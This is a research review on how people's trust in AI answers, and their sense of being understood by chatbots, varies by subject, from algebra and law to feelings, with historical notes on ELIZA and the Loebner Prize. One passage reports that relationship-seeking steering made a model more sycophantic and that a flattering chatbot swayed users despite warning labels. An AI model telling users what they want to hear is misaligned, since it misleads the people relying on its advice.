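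*Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' summary of the series, reports six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. People trusted algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. They thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. They were also less willing to rely on algorithms when mistakes would have serious consequences.

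In one experiment, people saw advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% clicked on the ad for the human and 1.6% on the ad for the algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human's ad and 0.5% on the algorithm's. But financial and dating advice differ in many ways besides objectivity, so this comparison cannot show why people avoided the dating algorithm.

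Another experiment kept the task constant. Participants received an algorithm's prediction of a stock index's value. Some had read that stock prices depend on objective numerical indicators, and others that they depend on feelings and intuition. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Both groups were predicting the same thing, so their beliefs about the subject must have caused the difference. When participants had also read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36 respectively, and Castelo and colleagues concluded that the effect had disappeared.

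People's beliefs about dating could change too. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes another experiment, which used two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. People clicked more often on the one claiming that quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner.

These results offer one possible explanation for the low reliance on AI agents in law. Mathematics looks objective to almost everyone, but a legal question can look objective, such as how many days' notice a tenant must give, or subjective, such as whether a landlord behaved reasonably. If people think of law mainly as argument and judgement, they might doubt a machine's legal answer even if they believe it has read the statutes. This explanation remains untested because Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants how objective the subjects seemed.

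People do not always prefer human advice, even before they have any evidence about its quality. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement across a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written each answer. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. The source may have mattered less because they had actual answers to judge, whereas someone choosing between two advertisements has only an expectation.

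### Capability and personal treatment

In a larger analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain why some studies find a preference for humans and others a preference for machines. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need to be treated as an individual.

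The researchers measured preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A positive value means people preferred AI. When people saw the AI as more capable than humans and personal treatment as unnecessary, d was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37), a small preference for AI. In all other cases it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37), a moderate preference for humans.

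In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues divided the contexts at the median for perceived capability and for the need for personal treatment:

| Perceived AI capability | Personal treatment less necessary | Personal treatment more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| Lower | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People preferred humans for personal tasks even where they thought highly of the machine. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer. Patients often want a human doctor even when an AI system is more accurate at spotting cancer in images, because they feel that medical decisions require somebody who understands their circumstances. They may believe the machine has subject understanding but want personal understanding as well.

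Results also vary a lot around these averages. Even for the capable, impersonal tasks in the table, the researchers estimated that 80% of comparable results would fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so people still prefer a human in some of these contexts.

The supplementary results are also evidence against a simple rule that people favour machines for technical subjects. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of 93 decision contexts involved. Neither rating helped predict when people would prefer AI. The rule would predict a preference for machines in contexts with much reasoning and little emotion, but people leaned slightly towards humans in those contexts (d = −0.17), a difference that could be due to chance.

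This seems to conflict with Castelo and colleagues, whose work the analysis includes, but a task can require a lot of reasoning without being objective in their sense. A judge weighing conflicting precedents, for example, reasons carefully about a question with no measurable answer. How capable people think machines are at a task may also matter more than how objective the task is or how much reasoning it requires. If people usually think machines are good at objective tasks, objectivity will predict trust, but only while they believe this.

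The law questions in the trivia game were not about the participants' own cases, so personal treatment cannot easily explain the gap between law and algebra, but perceived capability could. Both might matter in an actual legal conversation. Someone asking whether to accept a settlement after an accident needs personal treatment, unlike someone asking for the definition of negligence.

Qin and colleagues' evidence is a limited guide to chatbots. The articles date from 2000 to 2022, so almost all the research was done before the public had used ChatGPT, and much of it concerned robots, hiring software or other systems that do not hold conversations. The preference for AI was also stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, which is another reason not to assume that people who say they trust AI will rely on it.

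Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) also found that attitudes to AI vary with context. They combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), which varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. They argue that consumer resistance is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

### Irrelevant science and satisfying explanations

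Most of this research concerns beliefs that people bring to a conversation. Technical wording could have its own effect, but the clearest experiments on it use written explanations and do not involve machines.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they imagine someone else's. A bad explanation more or less restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The researchers then made a second version of each explanation by adding that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobes, a detail that did not help explain the finding.

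The 81 participants without training in neuroscience could generally tell good explanations from bad ones. But they found the bad explanations considerably more satisfying when these included the irrelevant neuroscience, which raised the average rating from unsatisfying to about the middle of the scale. Twenty-two students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience were also susceptible, even at the end of the course. Among 48 experts, the added neuroscience did not improve opinions of bad explanations, and it lowered opinions of good ones.

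The added sentences also made the explanations longer, which alone might have impressed readers. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that length and neuroscience each independently made explanations more satisfying. Plain references to the brain worked about as well as neuroscience jargon, so jargon alone cannot explain the appeal. Readers may instead think that an explanation has reached a deeper cause.

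Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure is a Reductive Allure*, tested that idea with explanations from six sciences, including physics, chemistry and biology. They added irrelevant information about smaller parts or more basic processes, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological finding. Participants generally preferred the versions with the added information. The effect was strongest when the researchers added neuroscience to explanations in psychology.

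Suppose someone asks a model why she forgets people's names. The model could reply that when she hears a name, she is usually thinking about what to say next and pays it little attention. It could also add that the hippocampus, a part of the brain, is involved in forming memories. This is true but does not help explain why she forgets names. If she reacts like Weisberg's participants, she will find the longer reply more satisfying, and she may take it as a sign that the model understands memory in depth. The experiments did not test that last inference, because participants rated the explanations and not whoever gave them.

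A scientific source can also make a statement with little scientific content seem more authoritative. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* reports that adults in 24 countries favoured a scientist over a spiritual leader as the source of obscure New Age statements. A user who regards a language model as a scientific instrument might similarly give it more credit than its words justify.

The effects of other wording choices seem to depend on the subject. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 people in the United States interact with what appeared to be a language model. When the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", participants thought its information more accurate and less risky, but in only one of the contexts tested. When it spoke its replies as well as displaying them, participants thought the information more accurate overall. Neither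 change made the answers more correct. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, people relied more on an agent that opened with a friendly phrase.

### Lay readers and experts on medical and legal answers

Medicine can rank near the top or the bottom for trust, depending on what researchers ask. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people rated short paragraphs of advice and information. They trusted those about medicine and wellness most, at an average of 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI-generated information. But *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* asked people how comfortable they would be relying on a language model instead of a web search for five health tasks, and they were least comfortable relying on it to answer medical questions.

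People can find a paragraph about medicine convincing and still want another source for decisions about their own health. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), 17 of 25 participants were reluctant to trust ChatGPT with a medical diagnosis, although they saw it as suitable for general information. Many pointed out that it could not examine a patient. This objection would also apply to a human doctor on the telephone, so it does not imply that ChatGPT understands medicine poorly.

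Broader surveys often find smaller differences between subjects. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they trusted language models at least somewhat on each of five topics, including law, health, elections and climate change. They generally trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more. An earlier survey of university students, *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), found that trust varied with how factual a task appeared, even where this did not match what ChatGPT could do.

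People can also give a language model's answers more credit when they do not know who wrote them than their stated trust in models would suggest. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people without medical training judge replies to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the replies on a health website, and a language model had generated the others, which physicians sorted by accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' replies from the model's. They rated the model's accurate replies as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors', and its inaccurate replies as about equal to the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate advice.

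Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) found something similar for law in *Objection Overruled!*, which reports three experiments with 288 people who were not lawyers. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer. This preference disappeared when they knew the source. In a separate experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of advice apart more often than chance. The model used more complex language than the lawyers, whose answers were longer. This complexity may have made the model's advice sound more expert, but the researchers did not vary complexity on its own.

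Lay readers are easier to mislead in some technical subjects than in others. *When AI Persuades* (2026) paired wrong answers with persuasive explanations. Trust stayed high or even rose in biology and medicine, but it fell in mathematics and law. In the trivia game, where participants had no answer to inspect, mathematics and law were at opposite ends. Once people can read an explanation, they may rely less on their expectations about machines and more on whether they can follow the reasoning. Laypeople can sometimes spot a gap in an argument, but they usually can't recognize a false claim about a drug interaction.

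Experts can use their knowledge of a subject to check a model's replies. A housing lawyer reading a reply about a tenant's notice period will know which exceptions it left out, and can ask a follow-up question that exposes a shallow answer. The experts in Weisberg and colleagues' study likewise recognised that the added neuroscience explained nothing. But expertise does not remove every bias. In the medical study by Shekar and colleagues, experts rated the model's replies higher when they did not know the source, so their opinion depended partly on the label. Knowing about computers is also different from knowing the subject under discussion. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, computer science students had more confidence than other students in ChatGPT's work on language-related tasks.

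## Feelings and personal problems

Laypeople often cannot check a model's medical advice, but a user who tells it about a quarrel with her sister can judge whether the reply fits. If it does, she may feel understood. She may also come to believe that the model has feelings, or begin to act on its advice. These three reactions often occur together between friends, but may occur separately with a model. She could feel understood while being sure that the model feels nothing, or follow its advice only because she has nobody else to ask at that hour.

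### A habit and a difficult feeling

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people in the United States bring two personal problems to a chatbot. One was a habit they wanted to improve, such as snacking late at night. The other was a recent situation that had brought up a difficult feeling, such as guilt after snapping at a partner. For each problem, participants described it in a couple of sentences, received one suggestion, and rated the chatbot. Because the same people judged both conversations, differences in their general opinion of chatbots cannot explain a difference between the topics.

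Participants rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 45.4 on a scale from 0 to 100 when they had discussed a feeling and 36.9 when they had discussed a habit. They also found it slightly warmer after discussing a feeling. But ratings of "understanding and trust" did not differ reliably between topics, averaging about 65 for feelings and 67 for habits. The topic also did not reliably change how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again for that kind of problem.

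A conversation about feelings therefore made the chatbot seem more responsive without clearly making it seem more understanding. The wording of the questions limits both findings. The score for "understanding and trust" combines three statements about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions with a fourth, "I trusted the chatbot." If discussing a feeling made people feel better understood but less trusting, the score could hide both changes. One of the six statements about emotional responsiveness is that the chatbot helped the user cope with an emotional situation. Somebody who had asked how to get to bed earlier might disagree only because they had no emotional situation to cope with.

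Cox and colleagues also varied what people saw before the suggestion appeared. Many chatbots now display a summary of their "thinking" while the user waits. One group saw a statement for five seconds about the chatbot's intention to be empathetic and non-judgemental, a second group saw one about its reliance on expert knowledge, and a third saw no statement. The chatbot generated its suggestions from the same instructions in all three groups, so the statements presented the chatbot in different ways but did not show how it had reached its answer. The table gives the average ratings.

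| Measure and topic | No thinking | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness, habit | 30.9 | 45.2 | 34.6 |
| Emotional responsiveness, feeling | 39.6 | 53.1 | 43.7 |
| Understanding and trust, habit | 63.3 | 66.5 | 72.2 |
| Understanding and trust, feeling | 60.1 | 64.3 | 71.1 |

Supportive thinking raised emotional responsiveness by about 14 points compared with no thinking, a larger effect than the topic had. Expert thinking raised "understanding and trust" by about 10 points, while supportive thinking did not reliably raise it. Neither effect depended on the topic, and even for problems about feelings, people gave the highest ratings for understanding and trust to the chatbot that presented itself as an expert.

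Some participants' comments were more about whether the style suited the subject. One who saw the supportive display thought that a habit "didn't necessitate deep emotional support." Another found the expert version competent and logical but did not want to discuss feelings with it. A third, who had asked about a loan application, complained that the chatbot explained how to fix it but ignored how the participant felt. This participant credited the chatbot with subject understanding but not personal understanding.

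The experiment covered only one exchange per problem. Both problems were personal, so it shows how feelings differ from habits but not from an impersonal subject such as algebra or politics.

### Feeling heard by a machine

In experiments for *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) kept the subject emotional and separately varied who wrote a reply and who participants believed had written it. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were truthful, these effects roughly cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by the chatbot and by other people, according to the summary of the work in *Third-party evaluators perceive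 AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of believing that a person wrote a reply from the effect of its wording. Across nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies, all written by a language model. Participants who believed a person had written their replies found them more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than those who did not.

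The effect seems robust. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the nine studies with a different model and 272 participants, and found a slightly larger effect than the original (Cohen's d of 0.47, compared with 0.34).

The label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), affective empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (caring about the person and wanting to help). In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues instructed the model to emphasise one kind at a time. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, people rated replies that emphasised cognitive empathy almost the same whether the replies were labelled as human or AI. They rated replies that emphasised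 sharing or caring as less empathic when they believed an AI had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern, in which the gap for cognitive empathy was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

This helps show whether people group recognising emotions with thinking or with feeling, which research on mind perception left open. Here they treated it more like thinking. They were nearly as willing to believe that an AI recognised what they felt as that a person did, but less willing to believe that the AI felt the same or cared. A user can therefore say that a chatbot understands her grief without implying that it grieves with her.

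An AI label lowers people's ratings of medical advice as well as emotional support. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found medical advice less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they believed it came from AI rather than a human. These effects are slightly smaller than the one Rubin and colleagues found in the study that Zhao repeated. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but there is little sign that an AI label lowers ratings of emotional support far more than ratings of medical advice.

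*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found that labels had even weaker effects on ratings of relationship advice. In the first of its two experiments, 641 people rated advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half. Readers saw the advice labelled as human, labelled as AI, or unlabelled, regardless of who had actually written it.

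On a five-point scale for how well the writer seemed to detect the friend's emotional state, readers gave GPT-4's advice 4.08 and the human advice 3.56. They also thought the writer of GPT-4's advice was more motivated to engage empathically. Ratings of whether the writer seemed to feel emotions similar to the friend's did not differ reliably. Advice labeled as AI-written got the lowest ratings in every comparison, but the differences between labels were small and did not meet the researchers' strict standard for significance.

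These results probably conflict with those of Rubin and colleagues partly because these readers were judging advice to somebody else. A person who has just described her own breakup may care whether anyone shares her sadness, while an onlooker can just assess the writing. The texts were also the ones earlier readers had thought most human. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* makes a related point about medicine. It cites a review that pooled 13 studies and found that AI was rated higher on perceived empathy, but those studies often used proxy raters instead of patients.

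The ratings by Festor and colleagues also show that a questionnaire answer may be weak evidence of belief. Readers who saw GPT-4's advice under an AI label still gave an average of 3.23 out of 5 to the statement that its author seemed to experience "similar emotions or situations," only slightly below the 3.34 average under a human label. Colombatto and colleagues' participants, by contrast, credited ChatGPT with very little capacity to feel. Readers of the breakup advice were probably describing the impression the text gave rather than a belief that a computer program had been through a breakup.

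People's preferences can also differ from their ratings. Festor and colleagues describe an experiment by Osborne and Bailey on advice about subjects such as travel, finance and relationships. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice higher than human advice even on subjects, including relationships, where they had said beforehand that they would prefer a human. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, many people chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply immediately. Some waited just to have a person read what they had written, even though they would get no answer. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) found a similar difference between ratings and choices. People may think a chatbot's reply is better written and still want another person to know what happened to them.

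### Comfort from something that does not judge

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* that seeming unfeeling can help a machine make people feel understood, though it can also be a disadvantage. They first asked 199 employed US adults what they expect of people and of AI systems. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the capacity for empathy at 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI. They rated the tendency to judge people negatively at 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI.

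In one experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a bookshop and listened to a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about the incident and then all heard the same supportive message, which half believed came from a coworker and half from an AI system. On a five-point scale, the AI group reported less fear that the supporter would think badly of them (3.00 against 3.45) and less stress (2.97 against 3.39). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, found similar benefits when the human supporter was a stranger on a hotline.

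Both experiments took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers later found the same reduction in fear when people talked to a real chatbot or a real person about their own bad encounters. In other studies, people thought that AI exceeded their expectations of empathy more than human supporters did, and this was associated with rating its support as more effective. All the incidents were minor, so the results may not apply to bereavement or abuse.

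These findings complicate the idea that people trust a model on a subject when they think it has the capacity the subject seems to require. Users who don't expect a chatbot to feel much may be more comfortable confiding in it, even though they find its sympathy less convincing. The two effects concern different outcomes, since Rubin and colleagues mainly asked how good a reply was, whereas Raveendhran and Foulk's first experiments measured how people felt about themselves after receiving one.

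It also doesn't always help when a model claims to have feelings. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 university students completed a short, scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked like either a machine or a human. The counsellor disclosed nothing about its own experiences, a little, or deep emotions. When it looked like a machine, students felt closest to it after a little disclosure and less close after a lot, and trust moved in the same direction. When it looked human, students generally rated it higher the deeper its disclosure. The topic was emotional in every session, so it cannot have caused these differences.

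Feeling heard may have practical effects. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports two studies in which replies from general-purpose language models made people who had experienced verbal harassment feel more heard and more confident that they could cope. A supportive conversation might increase people's confidence in themselves without increasing their reliance on a model, or the reverse.

### Four weeks of emotional or political conversation

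The best evidence on whether an emotional topic changes understanding, belief and reliance comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the population in age, gender and race. Participants talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished.

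The researchers randomly assigned each participant to emotional or political conversations. The emotional group chose from 25 topics about health, careers and relationships. The political group chose from 25 UK policy questions, and the AI argued in favour of the policy. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups cannot be due to lonely people seeking out emotional conversations.

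Kirk and colleagues separately varied how far the model tried to form a relationship with the user. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents how the model's internal calculations differ between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies. Adding this vector to those calculations made the model's replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal.

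There were five versions, including one without steering. The relationship-seeking versions used humour, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own. Since the researchers assigned style and topic independently, they could estimate the effect of each. The table compares emotional with political topics, and relationship-seeking with relationship-avoiding versions. All effects are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

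| Outcome | Effect of emotional topics | Effect of relationship-seeking style |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | +3.5 | +10.3 |
| Reported reliance | +8.6 | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +6.7 | +2.5 |
| Helpfulness | −4.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +5.7 | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +5.4 | +11.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +7.5 | +5.8 |

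People who discussed their own lives reported relying on the model more, even though they felt only slightly better understood and found the conversations less helpful. Feeling understood therefore does not fully explain reliance. The model's relationship-seeking style had about three times as much effect as emotional topics on perceived understanding, but only about a third as much on reported reliance.

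Perceived understanding and reliance also followed different patterns over time. Perceived understanding fell by an average of 1.7 points a week across all conditions, while the gap in reliance between the emotional and political groups grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The emotional group ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 standard deviations.

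The comparison between style and topic depends partly on how much the researchers varied each. They could have chosen a narrower range of styles, which would probably have produced smaller effects, or a topic further from emotional life than politics. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as a setting of 0.28, where 0 is the unsteered model and 1 is the warmest version. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the warmest one.

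The researchers used the same steering settings for both topics, but the model could still have responded with more sympathy to a divorce than to a question about taxes. Part of the effect of emotional topics might therefore come from the model's style rather than from the topics themselves.

In the political conversations, the AI argued for one side whatever the user thought, so users on the other side might have felt poorly understood because it kept disagreeing with them. This could make emotional topics seem to increase perceived understanding more than they do. In separate tests of the model, stronger relationship-seeking made it much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. People who felt that the warmer versions understood them may partly have been responding to agreement.

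The measure of perceived understanding combined three statements: that the user felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what the user was thinking or feeling, and that it "really understands me." All three concern personal understanding or closeness, not whether the AI understood politics or the subject of the user's problem. The 3.5 points therefore do not show that people thought the AI understood emotional subjects better than policy.

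A warm style also made the AI seem to know people better than it did. Half the participants talked to a version with a memory of earlier conversations, and half to one without. Among those whose AI had no memory, participants with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a relationship-avoiding version did. Tone alone can therefore give users the impression of a shared history, like the one between the AI therapist and Alex.

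### Whether the reliance questions suit politics

The measure behind the 8.6-point effect on reliance may favour the emotional group. Kirk and colleagues averaged participants' responses to two statements: that they wished to talk to the AI "about problems or decisions" between sessions, and that they had used information from the AI or acted on its advice that week.

A woman might spend a week discussing with an AI how to ask her manager for fewer hours. She has a decision to make and can try the AI's suggestion. A man who spends the week debating whether the government should nationalise the railways has learned some arguments but has little opportunity to act on them. He could use them in a conversation with friends, which the second statement would cover. But even if he trusts the AI as much as she does, he might give it lower ratings because his topic gave him less to do.

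This could explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The questions stayed the same throughout the month, so a poor fit with politics would not by itself make the gap grow. Emotional topics also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, which they could form without having received any advice to act on. But the companionship question is also biased, since a month of emotional conversation is closer to companionship than a month of political debate.

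Both statements are self-reports and don't measure whether acting on the advice was wise. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same decisions. Each week, Kirk and colleagues had all participants discuss moral dilemmas and a possible donation to charity with the AI. They plan to report those results separately. If the AI influenced the emotional group more on these shared tasks, how well the questions fit each group could not explain the difference.

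In another experiment, people discussed a personal issue with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A user might agree that a chatbot is only flattering her and still feel more certain that she was right to walk out of an argument.

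### Seeming conscious and being conscious

Kirk and colleagues asked participants how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions. They also asked whether AI is actually conscious, can feel emotions, is aware of its own existence, and feels pain or pleasure when people insult or thank it, and they combined these answers into a measure of belief. How conscious AI seemed to participants correlated only weakly with what they believed about it, at about 0.3.

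Emotional topics raised the impression of consciousness by 5.4 points, but this is not evidence that they made people believe AI is conscious. A relationship-seeking style raised that belief by 4.9 points, while the written results include no corresponding effect of topic. At the end of the month, most participants still did not believe that AI is truly conscious.

The effect of style on belief also appeared only after repeated conversations. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered the same questions a month later. Style made no significant difference to their beliefs. One-off experiments such as Cox and colleagues' might therefore miss changes in belief that take weeks to develop, whether from style or topic.

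A chatbot can seem conscious to someone while she is telling it about her divorce, and she may still say afterwards that it is not. The study therefore supports the claim that emotional topics make a chatbot seem to have a mind more than the claim that they convince people it has one.

### Personal topics and emotional dependence

A similar experiment appears to have had the opposite result for reliance. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, and to text or one of two voices. The personal group received a new prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for in life. The non-personal group received prompts on topics such as how historical events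 shaped modern technology. The open-ended group could discuss anything.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, people in the personal group ended the month slightly lonelier than those in the open-ended group (by 0.03 points on a four-point scale) but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06 points on a five-point scale). Both effects are very small, and Kirk and colleagues' result for reliance might suggest that the personal group would end up more dependent.

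The two studies measured different things, so they do not necessarily conflict. Fang and colleagues define emotional dependence as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. In the British study, reliance meant wanting to discuss problems and using the AI's advice. A person could take a chatbot's suggestion about her job every week and not mind if the service closed. The British study's closest measure to emotional dependence was sadness that the week's conversations were over, and Kirk and colleagues do not list it among the outcomes that emotional topics increased.

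The comparison groups also differed. Participants in the open-ended group were free to talk about their personal lives, and choosing the subject might itself encourage attachment. Someone assigned to reflect on gratitude may get less out of the conversation than someone who brings up a worry of her own. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, let the emotional group choose from a menu of topics and compared it with a group that talked about politics.

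The American results are also less secure than random assignment might suggest. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked to the chatbot each day, but the assigned topic affected that time. The open-ended group averaged 6.0 minutes, the personal group 5.1 and the non-personal group 4.9. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the treatment's estimated effect. They revised the paper in October 2025, and effects this small could easily change with a different analysis.

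The differences between personal and open-ended conversations faded with longer use and were no longer significant among the people who talked to the chatbot longest. But longer daily use was associated with a steeper rise in emotional dependence in the non-personal group than in the open-ended group. People chose how long to talk, so those who were already becoming attached may have stayed longer. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that only emotional conversations lead to emotional dependence, since regular conversations about a subject like history may too.

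## Everyday conversation

Although anyone can tell when a reply about the weather or a sandwich is silly, much everyday conversation is so undemanding that a program can take part without understanding anything. Such conversation is therefore a poor test of how much a language model understands.

In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) compared cocktail-party chatter with two physicists' discussion of an experiment. The chatter moves from topic to topic and rarely returns, so later remarks seldom affect questions raised earlier. The physicists keep going back to earlier points, and one sign that their discussion has succeeded is that it ends on the subject it began with. A party guest can get by responding only to the last remark, but a physicist who did this would soon be unable to follow the discussion.

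People may also miss or ignore replies that make no sense. *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) gives several reasons to expect this. One is that conveying information accurately can conflict with a speaker's other goals. A guest who wants a pleasant evening may not ask what an odd reply meant.

### How ELIZA kept a conversation going

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) explains that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not set out to invent the chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a script that listed keywords, each with templates for taking a sentence apart and stock phrases for building a reply from the pieces.

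Suppose a user types "I am nervous about the picnic on Saturday." A program like ELIZA would produce a reply in three steps:

1. It scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "am".
2. A template for that keyword splits the sentence into "I am" and "nervous about the picnic on Saturday".
3. The program drops "I am" and puts "How long have you been" in front of the rest.

The reply is "How long have you been nervous about the picnic on Saturday?" If the user then types "It sounds as if you pity me", another template matches "you" and the words after it, up to a final "me". The program keeps "pity", swaps the pronouns and answers, "What makes you think I pity you?" If she types "It might rain", which contains no keyword, the program falls back on an all-purpose remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something she said earlier.

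Now suppose she types "I am out of baking powder, so tell me what to use instead." Once ELIZA had found a keyword, it deleted everything after the next comma, so it would reply "How long have you been out of baking powder?" The program has done the same thing as before, but this reply is useless. Picnics and baking are both everyday subjects, but the baker needs a fact, while the nervous user may be content with a chance to say more.

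Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. He chose this role because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world." If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has some purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption herself, and that it helps her keep her sense of being understood. A sailor who got the same response from a harbour master would not make that assumption and would look for help elsewhere.

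The illusion depended on users' cooperation. Weizenbaum told them to imagine that they had a problem and were talking to a psychiatrist, and he found that the replies quickly got worse when users left that role. In his sample conversation, a woman talks about her boyfriend and her parents, and the exchange seems to develop naturally, but every reply except the last is based only on the sentence just before it.

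Weizenbaum also reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence that the program maintained the illusion well. But she may have asked only because she was writing something private, since people also want to be alone when they write in a diary.

### A whimsical program and a Shakespeare expert

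In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge could raise almost any subject. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize competition, held in Boston in 1991. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass the full test, so they limited each conversation to one topic and told judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile."

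Ten members of the public judged six programs and two people, spending about seven minutes with each. The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, problems in relationships, and school as a seven-year-old sees it. The two people discussed Shakespeare and women's clothing.

Joseph Weintraub's program won with whimsical conversation, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. It used much the same tricks as ELIZA. When a judge remarked that a poet's whimsy differs from most people's, the program repeated the sentence with "How do you know" in front. Shieber, a referee at the event, points out that whimsical conversation is a style, not a topic. A reply that makes no sense can pass as whimsy, so almost nothing the program wrote could count against it.

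By contrast, no judge mistook the program that made small talk for a human. An easy topic was therefore not enough on its own, and the winning program also had an excuse for its mistakes.

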